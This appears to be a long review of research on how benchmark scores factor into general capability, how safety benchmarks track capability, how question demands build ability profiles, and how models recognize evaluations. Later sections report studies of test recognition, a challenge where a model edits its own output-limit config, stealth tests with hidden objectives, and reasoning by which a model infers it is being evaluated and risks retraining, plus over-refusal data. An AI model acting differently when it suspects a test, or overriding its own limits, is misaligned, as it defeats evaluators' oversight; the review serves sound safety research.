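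The first dimension explains a smaller share of the variance when the tests are more varied. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a PCA of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single score. The data include tests of operating a computer, understanding video and playing games. The first dimension accounted for about half the variance, and its main weights were all positive and similar in size.

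The second dimension was more surprising. A model scores high on it by doing well at office work in a simulated company, at using a desktop computer and at the factory-building game Factorio, and by doing badly at video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The analyst showed this to a colleague, who replied "it's Claude". The five highest models on this dimension were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the dimension was named "Claudiness".

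Claudiness is the leftover dimension most relevant to autonomous replication, because copying a model to another machine takes many steps at a computer but doesn't require competition mathematics. However, its statistical significance was borderline, and Epoch AI did not compare it with any dangerous behavior. It is also confounded with the developer. If Claude models replicated more or less often than others, it would be unclear from the scores whether the cause was their skill with computers or something else about Anthropic's training.

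### Why the studies disagree on the number of factors

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The factors include general language understanding, comprehension of long documents, specialist knowledge, precision and graduate-level reasoning. All eight reappeared when the researchers left out a random 30% of the models, but some merged or disappeared when they used six or seven factors instead. They do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

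| Study | Models | Benchmarks | What it found | Rule for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors | Balance of fit and simplicity |
| Krakauer | 19 with full scores | 5 | One dimension with 90% of the variance | Comparison with shuffled data |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight uncorrelated factors | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85% of the variance |
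| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those in its index from 2023 on | One dimension with about half, and a borderline second | Comparison with random data |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Factor analysis can find a factor only if several tests share it, so five benchmarks could never reveal eight factors. Adding ten chess benchmarks would probably produce a chess factor. Maimon and colleagues included many short language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and nine of these define their first factor.

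The number of dimensions found also depends on the rule for counting them. An old rule of thumb keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, because it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark. A stricter method shuffles each column of the table separately, which removes any real connection between benchmarks, and keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all of those from shuffled tables. On six benchmarks and nine models, Krakauer found a second eigenvalue of 1.49, which the rule of thumb would count as a second dimension. But in 95% of cases, shuffled tables of that size gave second eigenvalues of up to 1.92, so chance alone could have produced 1.49. By the stricter method, Krakauer never found more than one dimension.

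The rotation also differs, since Maimon and colleagues required their factors to be uncorrelated while the 2023 study let them correlate. When factors must be uncorrelated, the general ability common to all the tests can't show up as correlation between them, so it is spread across the eight factors. Their result therefore doesn't contradict a dominant first dimension.

The choice of models also affects how strongly benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI warns that correlations will be stronger for benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Another includes only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns accounted for size differently,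 with a statistical model in which a network's scale affects its capabilities, which in turn affect its scores. When scale was modeled this way, the dominant factor disappeared. The remaining capabilities also predicted benchmarks outside the analysis better than a PCA-based approach did.

A stable factor can still have a misleading name. Maimon and colleagues had two language models suggest names from the tasks with the highest loadings. MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, loads most strongly on a factor called "Entailment & Bias". School arithmetic loads on the factors for specialist knowledge and precision, and isn't among the main tasks for graduate-level reasoning. No task loads above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgment, so a safety researcher who wanted to use it as a predictor would have very little to measure it with.

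The same study tested how well its factors predict a model's popularity, but not how well they predict danger. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. For the 13 models with both factor scores and Arena rankings, the average of the eight factor scores correlated 0.73 with the ranking. A plain average of the task scores correlated about 0.86, and a single question-answering benchmark correlated 0.97. The factors therefore predicted the votes less well than either simpler measure, although the 0.97 is partly luck because it was the best result from 44 benchmarks on only 13 models. The researchers see the result as a weakness of Arena, whose voters they say reward a narrow set of skills, and they may be right.

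### Labels and scoring formats

Desai and colleagues sorted 56 benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, instead of extracting factors. Seventeen were capability benchmarks, labeled reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarization. The other 39 were safety benchmarks under seven labels, including bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. The researchers ran 53 models on all 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings.

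The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, the ranking depended on how models formatted their answers. The instructions for one of these called for single-word answers, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north" for the way from the office to the garden. Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

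If "reasoning" and "knowledge" name different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with different capability labels often correlated as strongly as benchmarks with the same label, and that only summarization was distinct from the others. Epoch AI had found a somewhat larger difference on its own benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.79 within categories such as mathematics and coding, and 0.68 between categories.

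Desai and colleagues then repeated the comparison with answers to individual questions. They used a statistical model that takes an AI model's ability and a question's difficulty and predicts whether the AI model will answer correctly. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the statistical model once with a single ability for both and once with a separate ability for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and used AUROC to measure how well each version predicted them. Separate abilities improved the AUROC by an average of 0.011 when the pair was a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore improved predictions less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another.

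The method can detect a difference when one exists. Some benchmarks measure over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so over-refusal benchmarks and harmful-request benchmarks rank models in nearly opposite orders. Using separate abilities improved the AUROC for these pairs by 0.062, the largest gain for any pair of labels.

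Safety benchmarks had a different problem, because many correlations between benchmarks with the same label were close to zero or negative. This was true for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are bad, since a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts. But a developer who reports a good score on one bias benchmark has shown little about how the model would do on another.

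How a benchmark is scored can affect model rankings more than what it is about. In one study, the gender and race versions of one bias benchmark ranked models more similarly than two different benchmarks of gender bias did. The study also compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in three scoring formats (multiple choice, short answers that must match a key, and free answers graded by a language model). A shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

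With the formats reduced to two, graded by a language model or not, concept no longer predicted similarity at all. This second result is harder to interpret because every benchmark graded by a language model was a refusal benchmark. The apparent effect of format could therefore largely be the difference between refusing a request and answering a question. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark helps to separate the two explanations, because its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the other refusal tests.

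A few benchmarks seem to be mislabeled. BBQ, the bias benchmark that developers most often report, includes questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The 2023 factor analysis had already placed it on the reasoning factor.

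Desai and colleagues left general ability in their data. They suggest that later work remove the first dimension before comparing labels, because it might be hiding a difference between reasoning and knowledge. Their results held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

### Safety benchmarks and general capability

If many capability labels reflect one dimension, safety labels might too. Ren and colleagues tested this in 2024 by correlating safety benchmarks with their general capability score, after rescaling each benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. They call presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing". The table gives results for chat models.

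| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Equal treatment in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training | −0.28 to −0.43 |
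| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined correlated closely with capability. Most of these score models on correct answers of some kind, and better models give more of them. Among the ethics benchmarks, scores on the one that tests moral knowledge rose with capability, while scores on the two that test how models tend to behave did not. Ren and colleagues mention this split between knowledge and propensity but advise against relying on it without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability.

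The researchers wanted safety research that does more than benefit from better models, so they took a negative correlation as evidence that a benchmark is hard to misuse. For predicting danger, it doesn't matter whether the correlation is positive or negative. A correlation of −0.67 means that a tester who knows a model's general capability can make a fair guess at how readily it agrees with users. The same is true of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, where the correlations are even stronger. Benchmarks near the middle of the table, such as resistance to jailbreaks, leave the most room for another predictor.

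Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and how strongly it correlates with accuracy across language models depends on the measure. The Brier score, a common measure, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a term that gets smaller when a model is nearly always right. This second term accounts for most of the difference between models, so a researcher who used the Brier score to measure metacognition would mostly be measuring accuracy.

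Later work supports the main finding. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were often more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behavior the relationship was strongly negative, so more capable models looked less safe. Ren and colleagues found bias mostly unrelated to capability, but their results on the bias benchmark BBQ depended on the type of question. The correlation with capability was −0.37 for questions with too little information to answer and 0.77 for questions whose answer is in the text. Desai and colleagues averaged the two types, which may explain why the studies seem to disagree about bias.

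The later study also shows how propensity can distort a capability score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Its low score reflects these refusals, so someone who read it as a measure of knowledge would underestimate what the model could do for a user who got past them.

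### What weak separation means for prediction

Components that barely separate can hardly have separate predictive power. Return to the three invented tests that correlate at 0.8, and suppose that noise makes up 10% of the variance in each score. Suppose also that metacognition alone causes some dangerous behavior, so that a model's true metacognitive ability completely determines how much of it the model shows. The metacognition test and the plain average of all three tests would then correlate with the behavior as follows:

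Metacognition test: 0.9 / √0.9 ≈ 0.95

Average of the three: 0.833 / √(0.9 × 0.867) ≈ 0.94

Here 0.9 is the variance of true metacognitive ability, 0.833 is its average covariance with the three tests, and 0.867 is the variance of the average of the three tests. A study with a few dozen models could not distinguish a correlation of 0.95 from one of 0.94. Reasoning does not cause the behavior in this example, but the reasoning test would still correlate with it at 0.84. A researcher who had tested only reasoning might well conclude that reasoning makes models dangerous.

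If the tests correlated at 0.5 instead, the average would correlate with the behavior at 0.82 and the reasoning test would correlate with it at 0.53, so the metacognition test would have a visible advantage. The typical correlation between real capability benchmarks was 0.56 in the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, 0.68 in the data of Ren and colleagues, 0.73 for Epoch AI and 0.82 for Krakauer. The first three values fall between the two cases, and the fourth is just above them. Some separate predictive power is therefore possible, but claiming it for a component requires evidence that the component predicts the behavior better than an average of other tests does.

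Across the three-part split, the evidence is strongest against treating reasoning and knowledge as separate predictors. None of the factor studies found a factor for planning or metacognition, and neither is among the four capability labels that Desai and colleagues used. Calibration error is the closest thing to a metacognition test in these data, and its low correlation with accuracy suggests that metacognition may separate better than reasoning does. But the low correlation could also come from noise in the measure, which would make it a poor predictor of anything else too.

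### Where separate components could still appear

Variation that the first dimension doesn't explain can matter even when it is small, if the outcome depends on it. The second dimension in Epoch AI's data might matter in this way for tasks that need long work at a computer. To be useful, such variation should also be stable over time, and the evidence for that is mixed. After removing the first dimension, Krakauer found that the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science fell from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next, while the correlation between school arithmetic and graduate science barely changed, from −0.74 to −0.77. Each period had only seven models, and removing the first dimension made some negative correlation inevitable.

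The general dimension may also reflect commercial demand more than the nature of intelligence. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single ability underlies performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are unrelated, but developers train for each separately because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI's analyst regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

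If the correlation between components is contingent, a narrow model could break it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, could only play Go. A developer could similarly train a model to administer computer networks and neglect its other abilities. Such a model would look weak on a general score, and correlations among all-purpose models would not apply to it, but evaluators could get a proper warning from a test of the relevant component. This seems the best practical reason to keep testing components, even if the tests add no information about ordinary models.

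Finally, the benchmarks themselves may make the components look less separate than they are. Burnell and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that many HELM tasks were built around a format, such as question answering, rather than a mental ability. An arithmetic word problem, for example, tests both reading and calculation. If every benchmark required reading, differences in reading ability would affect all the scores and make the other abilities look more closely related than they are. Maimon and colleagues found signs that benchmarks mix abilities in this way. Two question-answering benchmarks belonged to different factors, apparently because one requires deriving results in physics and the other requires finding evidence in a text.

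This objection is fair, but it doesn't show that purer tests would separate the components. To find out, someone has to build those tests and give them to many models. The 2023 study suggests disabling parts of a model and testing each altered version. If one alteration damaged planning and left reasoning intact, and another did the reverse, that would be much better evidence for two components than correlations between scores across finished models. Researchers can also rate what each question demands and build a profile of a single model from its answers, without needing to test many models.

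## Scoring the demands of tasks to build ability profiles

The results of factor studies depend on which models and benchmarks are in the data, so they can change whenever a new generation of models arrives. Another approach is to rate how much logic, knowledge or self-monitoring each question requires, then find the level at which a single model begins to fail. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of this kind, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and build ability profiles of 15 language models.

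### Rating a question

The researchers wrote a rubric, or scoring guide, for each of 18 scales. Each rubric describes what the scale covers and defines each level from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand), with three example tasks per level. GPT-4o then rated each question against each rubric, writing out its reasoning before choosing a level. This produced 289,944 ratings.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
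| Cognitive (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking processes; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modeling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday knowledge; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
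| Extraneous (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere); volume (how long a fully competent person would need) |

A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options. No scale covers planning. Volume comes closest to measuring long-horizon action, but it reflects only how long a task takes, so ten easy sums can score as high as one difficult plan.

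The levels are supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about 3 people in 1,000 could answer a level-3 question, and each further level divides that number by ten.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five authors rated a sample of 50 questions per scale, three to a question, and discussed any large disagreements. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and anything above 0.7 counts as good, GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86. Before the discussion, the authors' agreement with one another was 0.83. Raters who had no part in the project might agree less.

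GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. This was true even for methods that didn't use its ratings, so it isn't good evidence that the ratings reflect GPT-4o's own weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, agreed with the human consensus almost as well (0.83), and its ratings were similarly useful for prediction. A much smaller Llama model from Meta reached 0.74, and predictions based on its ratings were somewhat worse. The method therefore requires a capable rater, but probably not GPT-4o in particular.

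### What the metacognition and social scales cover

In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) printed the rubrics in full. Three of the cognitive scales concern metacognition:

- **Identifying relevant information** is about how hard it is to work out which details matter. Asking how many apples John has, when he has 5 apples and 3 oranges, is level 1. A cryptic crossword clue is level 5+.
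- **Critical thinking processes** is about how much people must monitor and regulate their own thinking. Matching "big" with "large" is level 1. Judging a complex court case while watching for one's own biases about the defendant is level 5+.
- **Calibrating knowns and unknowns** is about how hard it is to tell whether one knows the answer. The exact number of hairs on Barack Obama's head one morning is level 1, because it is obvious that nobody knows. Deciding which diagnoses to rule out for a patient with fever, fatigue and joint pain is level 4.

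These are ratings of the questions, and a model gets credit for answering correctly. Most of the battery doesn't require a model to report its confidence, so it could have a high "calibration" ability on this scale and still be badly overconfident.

The mind-modeling scale starts with tasks that involve no other minds, such as a Sudoku, then moves to imitation and to guessing what somebody wants. Level 3 includes finding a good hiding place by imagining where the seeker will look. Level 4 includes the Sally–Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. Level 5+ includes leading a negotiation in which each party has different beliefs about the others' intentions. Deceiving someone would require this kind of understanding, but no level requires the test-taker to mislead anyone.

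### Reading an ability off the curve

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale at a time. For knowledge of natural sciences, they keep only the questions on which no other scale has a higher rating, which leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. A failure on these questions is less likely to have another cause. They then plot the share that the model answered correctly at each level of the scale and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

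The curve comes from item response theory, a branch of psychology that relates a person's ability and a question's difficulty to the chance of a correct answer. In its two-parameter logistic form, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

P is the chance of success, and *a* is how steeply P falls as questions get harder. In ordinary item response theory, researchers estimate difficulty from how many test-takers fail a question. ADeLe uses the rating as the difficulty, so other models' answers don't affect it.

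Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model in the study, had an ability of 4.3 on natural sciences. Suppose that *a* is 1. Its chance of answering a level-3 question is then

1 / (1 + exp(−1 × (4.3 − 3))) = 1 / (1 + 0.273) ≈ 0.79

For a level-5 question, the chance falls to 0.33. With a steeper curve, where *a* is 2, the two chances would be 0.93 and 0.20.

Unlike average accuracy, this ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Llama answered 62% of the 3,785 questions correctly. If the test repeated its 699 level-5 questions 500 times, Llama's average accuracy would fall below 40%, but its accuracy at each level would stay the same, and therefore so would its ability.

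Most real tasks make several demands at once. An invented example is a task that requires level-2 logic and level-4 mind modeling, given to a model with abilities of 4.5 and 3 on those scales. With *a* at 1, the two curves give chances of success of 0.92 and 0.27. The plain average is 0.60, while the geometric mean, which gives more weight to the weak ability, is 0.50. Zhou and colleagues tried both kinds of average across all their scales. An average between the two predicted best, although the differences were small. Strong reasoning therefore seems to make up only partly for weak social understanding.

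The method's weak point is that questions rated high on one demand tend to be rated high on others. Across the battery, ratings for abstraction correlated above 0.8 with those for metacognition and logical reasoning. For each ability's curve, the filter removes questions on which another demand is higher, but it keeps ties. A question rated 4 on all three scales therefore counts toward all three curves, and a wrong answer lowers all three ability scores. This matters little for predicting whether a model will succeed, but it makes it hard to attribute a failure to poor metacognition.

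Even so, the profiles separate knowledge from reasoning more clearly than the benchmark correlations did. Knowledge abilities mostly increased with model size. Logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information and mind modeling were all higher in models that reason at length before answering, including some quite small ones. These models were also allowed about eight times as much text, which may explain part of the difference. The mind modeling result is the least certain because only about 300 questions tested it.

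### Predicting success on new tasks

A profile describes questions that a model has already answered. To test whether they could predict success on other questions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which combines many decision trees, for each model. Each forest received only a question's 19 numbers, not its text, and estimated the chance of a correct answer.

They compared it with two predictors that used the text: a small Llama model fine-tuned for this purpose and a random forest given the average of the question's word embeddings. The table shows average AUROCs, including results for smaller sets of ratings from the preprint.

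| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 demand measures | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Six most useful demand measures | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The ratings had no advantage in AUROC on familiar tasks but held up better on unfamiliar ones. The probabilities they predicted were also more accurate, off by about 4 percentage points on average on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the trained Llama model. Predicting from a model's average accuracy gives every question the same chance of success, so its AUROC is 0.5.

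The averages hide worse predictions for stronger models. On new benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. The trained Llama model did about as well for o1 (0.70). One reason is that o1 answered 84% of the battery correctly and often succeeded even at level 5, which left few failures to learn from. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the battery would need harder questions to profile them well.

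The most useful measure for predicting correct answers was calibrating knowns and unknowns. The rest of the top six were unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. The first and last of these six are two of the three metacognition scales, but their ranking is weak evidence that metacognition is a special ability. Questions that leave people unsure whether they know the answer are usually hard, so the calibration scale may largely measure overall difficulty.

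That scale also did little to separate the models, because its curves were steep but looked similar for all 15. It helps predict which questions a model will fail, but a developer deciding which model needs extra safeguards has to know how models differ. The scales for mind modeling and identifying relevant information separated reasoning models from the others much better.

To show that separate scales add something, a study would also have to compare them with a single rating of overall difficulty, which the main comparisons don't include. The closest result used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, and achieved 0.74 on familiar tasks without any rating of reasoning, knowledge or metacognition. Adding the other 16 scales raised that to 0.84, but some of the gain may come from a better estimate of how hard each question is.

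### Calibrating the scales against people

The original levels were based on the assumption that each step up a scale leaves a tenth as many people able to answer. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked this against human results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and the public ICAR reasoning tests. They rated the questions with the ADeLe rubrics and estimated what share of the world's population could answer each one.

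No test has been taken by a sample of the whole world's population, so language models estimated what share of all people would answer each question correctly. Each model received the question, a description of the people who had taken the test, and their success rate. The researchers then calculated a base for each group of scales, the factor by which the number of successful people falls with each step up in level.

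The original assumption was a base of 10 for every scale. The new estimates were about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition, 5.1 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. Going from level 2 to level 4 would cut the number of people who succeed by a factor of about 1,000 for volume (32²) and 45 for metacognition (6.7²), and hardly at all for comprehension. A model with an ability of 4 on two scales may therefore be far beyond most people on one scale but ordinary on the other.

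The social scale is the one closest to deception, and its levels are the least reliable. Questions rated higher on it appeared easier for people, which Romero and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples at levels 3 and 4. The rubric may also be at fault. It places the Sally–Anne test at level 4, which only about 3 in 10,000 people should reach under the original rule, but most five-year-olds pass the test.

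The other bases are provisional too. In tests of whether language models could predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's, the models did well on ICAR, with average errors of 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroup's own rates correlated at about 0.83, so the models' adjustments made the ranking of questions worse. The world-population estimates are even harder to check, because nobody has the true figures.

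### Applying the scales to dangerous-capability tests

Nobody appears to have published ADeLe ratings for a dangerous-capability test. As of May 2026, the 20 benchmarks on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* website cover subjects such as law school admission, chemistry, mathematics, medical calculations and questions about dates. TruthQuest consists of logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, and the model has to work out who is lying but never has to lie itself. Romero and colleagues added only school and reasoning tests.

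The safety uses are still proposals. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the scales to propensities and to agents, and using profiles to guide red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For example, if a model's profile showed weak metacognition, testers could write prompts that demand a lot of it. Supporters of the method have also suggested rating deception benchmarks to see how much they depend on programming knowledge, planning, metacognition or social skill. They hope to find ability levels that call for extra caution. They also expect to add scales for planning and carrying out plans, which the current 18 scales don't cover.

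The best argument for these proposals comes from the ratings of ordinary benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of 20 benchmarks covered a good range of the ability it was meant to test while making few other demands, and none did both. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, depended mostly on attention and scanning. One of the smaller reasoning models scored 90.5% on one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another because, according to the ratings, the second demands far more reasoning. A deception benchmark might likewise depend mostly on reading long documents. Its scores would then rise as models got better at reading, even if they got no better at deceiving.

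A proper trial would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could rate every task in a replication test, use existing profiles to predict which tasks each model would complete, and then run the test. To see whether the separate scales help, they would compare these predictions with ones made from each model's overall accuracy and a single difficulty rating per task.

Two practical problems could limit this approach. GPT-4o gave no usable rating for 0.9% of the questions, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged them. Filters would presumably flag questions about weapons or hacking more often, though an open-weight rater such as DeepSeek-V3 might avoid this. Agent tasks are also harder to rate in advance than exam questions, because the demands of a task such as a replication attempt depend on what goes wrong along the way.

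An ability profile could correctly predict that a model can convince a stranger it is human, but it would not show whether the model would try. Refusals scored as wrong answers, like Claude Sonnet 4.5's on WMDP, would also make a model's abilities look lower than they are. Extending the curve to propensities would require different data, from situations where a model can misbehave but might not.

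## Situational awareness: which abilities let a model recognize a test

A model could recognize a test in at least three ways. It could use pattern recognition to notice the style, because ordinary users rarely send questions with four lettered options. It could use reasoning to combine clues, such as a company mailbox that holds only five messages, one of which reveals a secret password. Or it could use self-knowledge, such as the fact that developers test models like it before release. Most taxonomies place self-knowledge under metacognition.

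The three explanations lead to different predictions. If models rely on style, they should be less likely to recognize a test that has been reformatted. If they rely on reasoning, they should recognize tests more often in thinking mode. If they rely on self-knowledge, training that teaches a model what it is should make it better at recognizing tests. Researchers have tested the first two predictions directly, but the third only indirectly.

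### Questions, challenges and transcripts

The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), published by Rudolf Laine and colleagues in 2024, covers seven aspects of situational awareness. In one part, which most of the later studies reuse, the model has to tell whether each of 400 short texts comes from a test or from real use. One text asks for a lecture on the critical path method, a technique for planning projects.

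Laine and colleagues reported that general knowledge scores only partly predicted scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). Chat models also scored higher than their base models on SAD, but not on general knowledge. This was an early sign that situational awareness is more than general ability, although a knowledge test is a narrower measure than a general capability score.

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote eleven challenges in which a model works as an agent and often has to notice something about its own setup to succeed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one called "Max Tokens". The model's configuration file limits how much text it can produce at a time, but its task requires a longer output. To finish, the model has to notice the limit and edit the file.

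Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven challenges in November 2025. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a success rate of almost 100% on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, including Max Tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro was inconsistent on the others, so it stayed below the company's alert threshold. It took the tests in Deep Think mode, a setting for extended reasoning.

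Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the older model on a companion set of stealth tests, in which a model pursues a hidden objective without raising suspicion. Situational awareness and stealth can therefore improve separately, even though Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* tracks them under a single capability level. Better reasoning is a plausible cause of the gain in situational awareness, since Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much better on reasoning benchmarks. But the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

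Most research on whether models recognize tests uses transcripts. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models to identify the tests. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts. This method measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked. Whether it checks for a test unprompted, and whether it then behaves differently, depends on its tendencies.

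### How well frontier models do

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the transcript method for newer models. It has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model under study (the "judge") answers up to five questions, such as whether the user seems to have a genuine need. The transcript's score is the fraction of answers that point to a test.

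The researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose each judge's questions from a list of 20. They found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than the gap between some of the models.

Across 12 judges, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models did better within each closed family:

| Family | AUROC, oldest to newest |
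|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open-weight models | Between 0.78 and 0.81, not ordered by date |

This trend is consistent with test recognition being a separate and growing danger, but also with it simply following general capability. The oldest Anthropic model in the comparison, Haiku, is also from the company's line of small models, so the jump from 0.76 to 0.88 could reflect size, release date, or both.

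Li and colleagues also found that the judges' scores depended partly on which model had written a conversation. Six models each judged how closely conversations written by all six resembled real use. Every conversation came from real use, so the writer should have made no difference, but it accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use. When the judges rewrote up to the last nine messages of each conversation, the original writer still accounted for at least 8.4% of the variance.

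Most of this effect traced back to the models' writing style, and less of it to what users had asked for. Frontier models therefore rely partly on surface patterns too, at least when they judge transcripts. The same experiment weakly suggests that models either didn't recognize their own family's writing or didn't use that knowledge when scoring, because they gave similar average scores to conversations from their own family (0.50) and from others (0.52).

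Those averages also show that the judges were too suspicious, since about half of their answers about real conversations indicated a test. AUROC doesn't measure this bias because it depends only on whether test transcripts score higher than real ones. Mistaking a real situation for a test also has consequences. In several incidents in 2026, models treated real computer systems as simulated.

A judge's verdict can also depend on the question it is asked. When researchers asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, its answers almost never indicated a test, but at least 89% did when they asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers are defensible because the benchmarks consist of practical tasks that someone assembled to measure models. Recognizing a test therefore involves at least two judgments, about how realistic the work is and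 about who wanted it done.

### The argument that better reasoning must raise awareness

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning is the component that matters. They distinguish three kinds: deduction, which draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are; induction, which generalizes from examples; and abduction, which looks for the best explanation of observations. They argue that each kind produces part of situational awareness when a model applies it to itself.

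In one example of deduction, a model starts from the premise that safety evaluations involve increasingly sensitive requests. The current conversation follows this pattern, so the model infers that it is probably being evaluated. From the further premise that developers retrain systems that fail, it infers that a bad answer could lead to its own modification. Linking these steps may require stronger reasoning than completing just one of them.

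A model might learn by induction that people who methodically probe its limits are usually evaluators. It might also notice that it is consistently cautious about certain topics and infer by abduction that its developers trained it to be. Sahoo and colleagues describe five levels of awareness, from a model knowing that it is an AI to predicting its own behavior, and say that the highest level requires deduction as well as induction and abduction.

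They present the argument as a series of propositions with proofs. Only some of the steps are matters of logic:

| Step | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | A valid rule of inference is valid for every subject, including the reasoner itself | Formal; it follows from the definition of validity |
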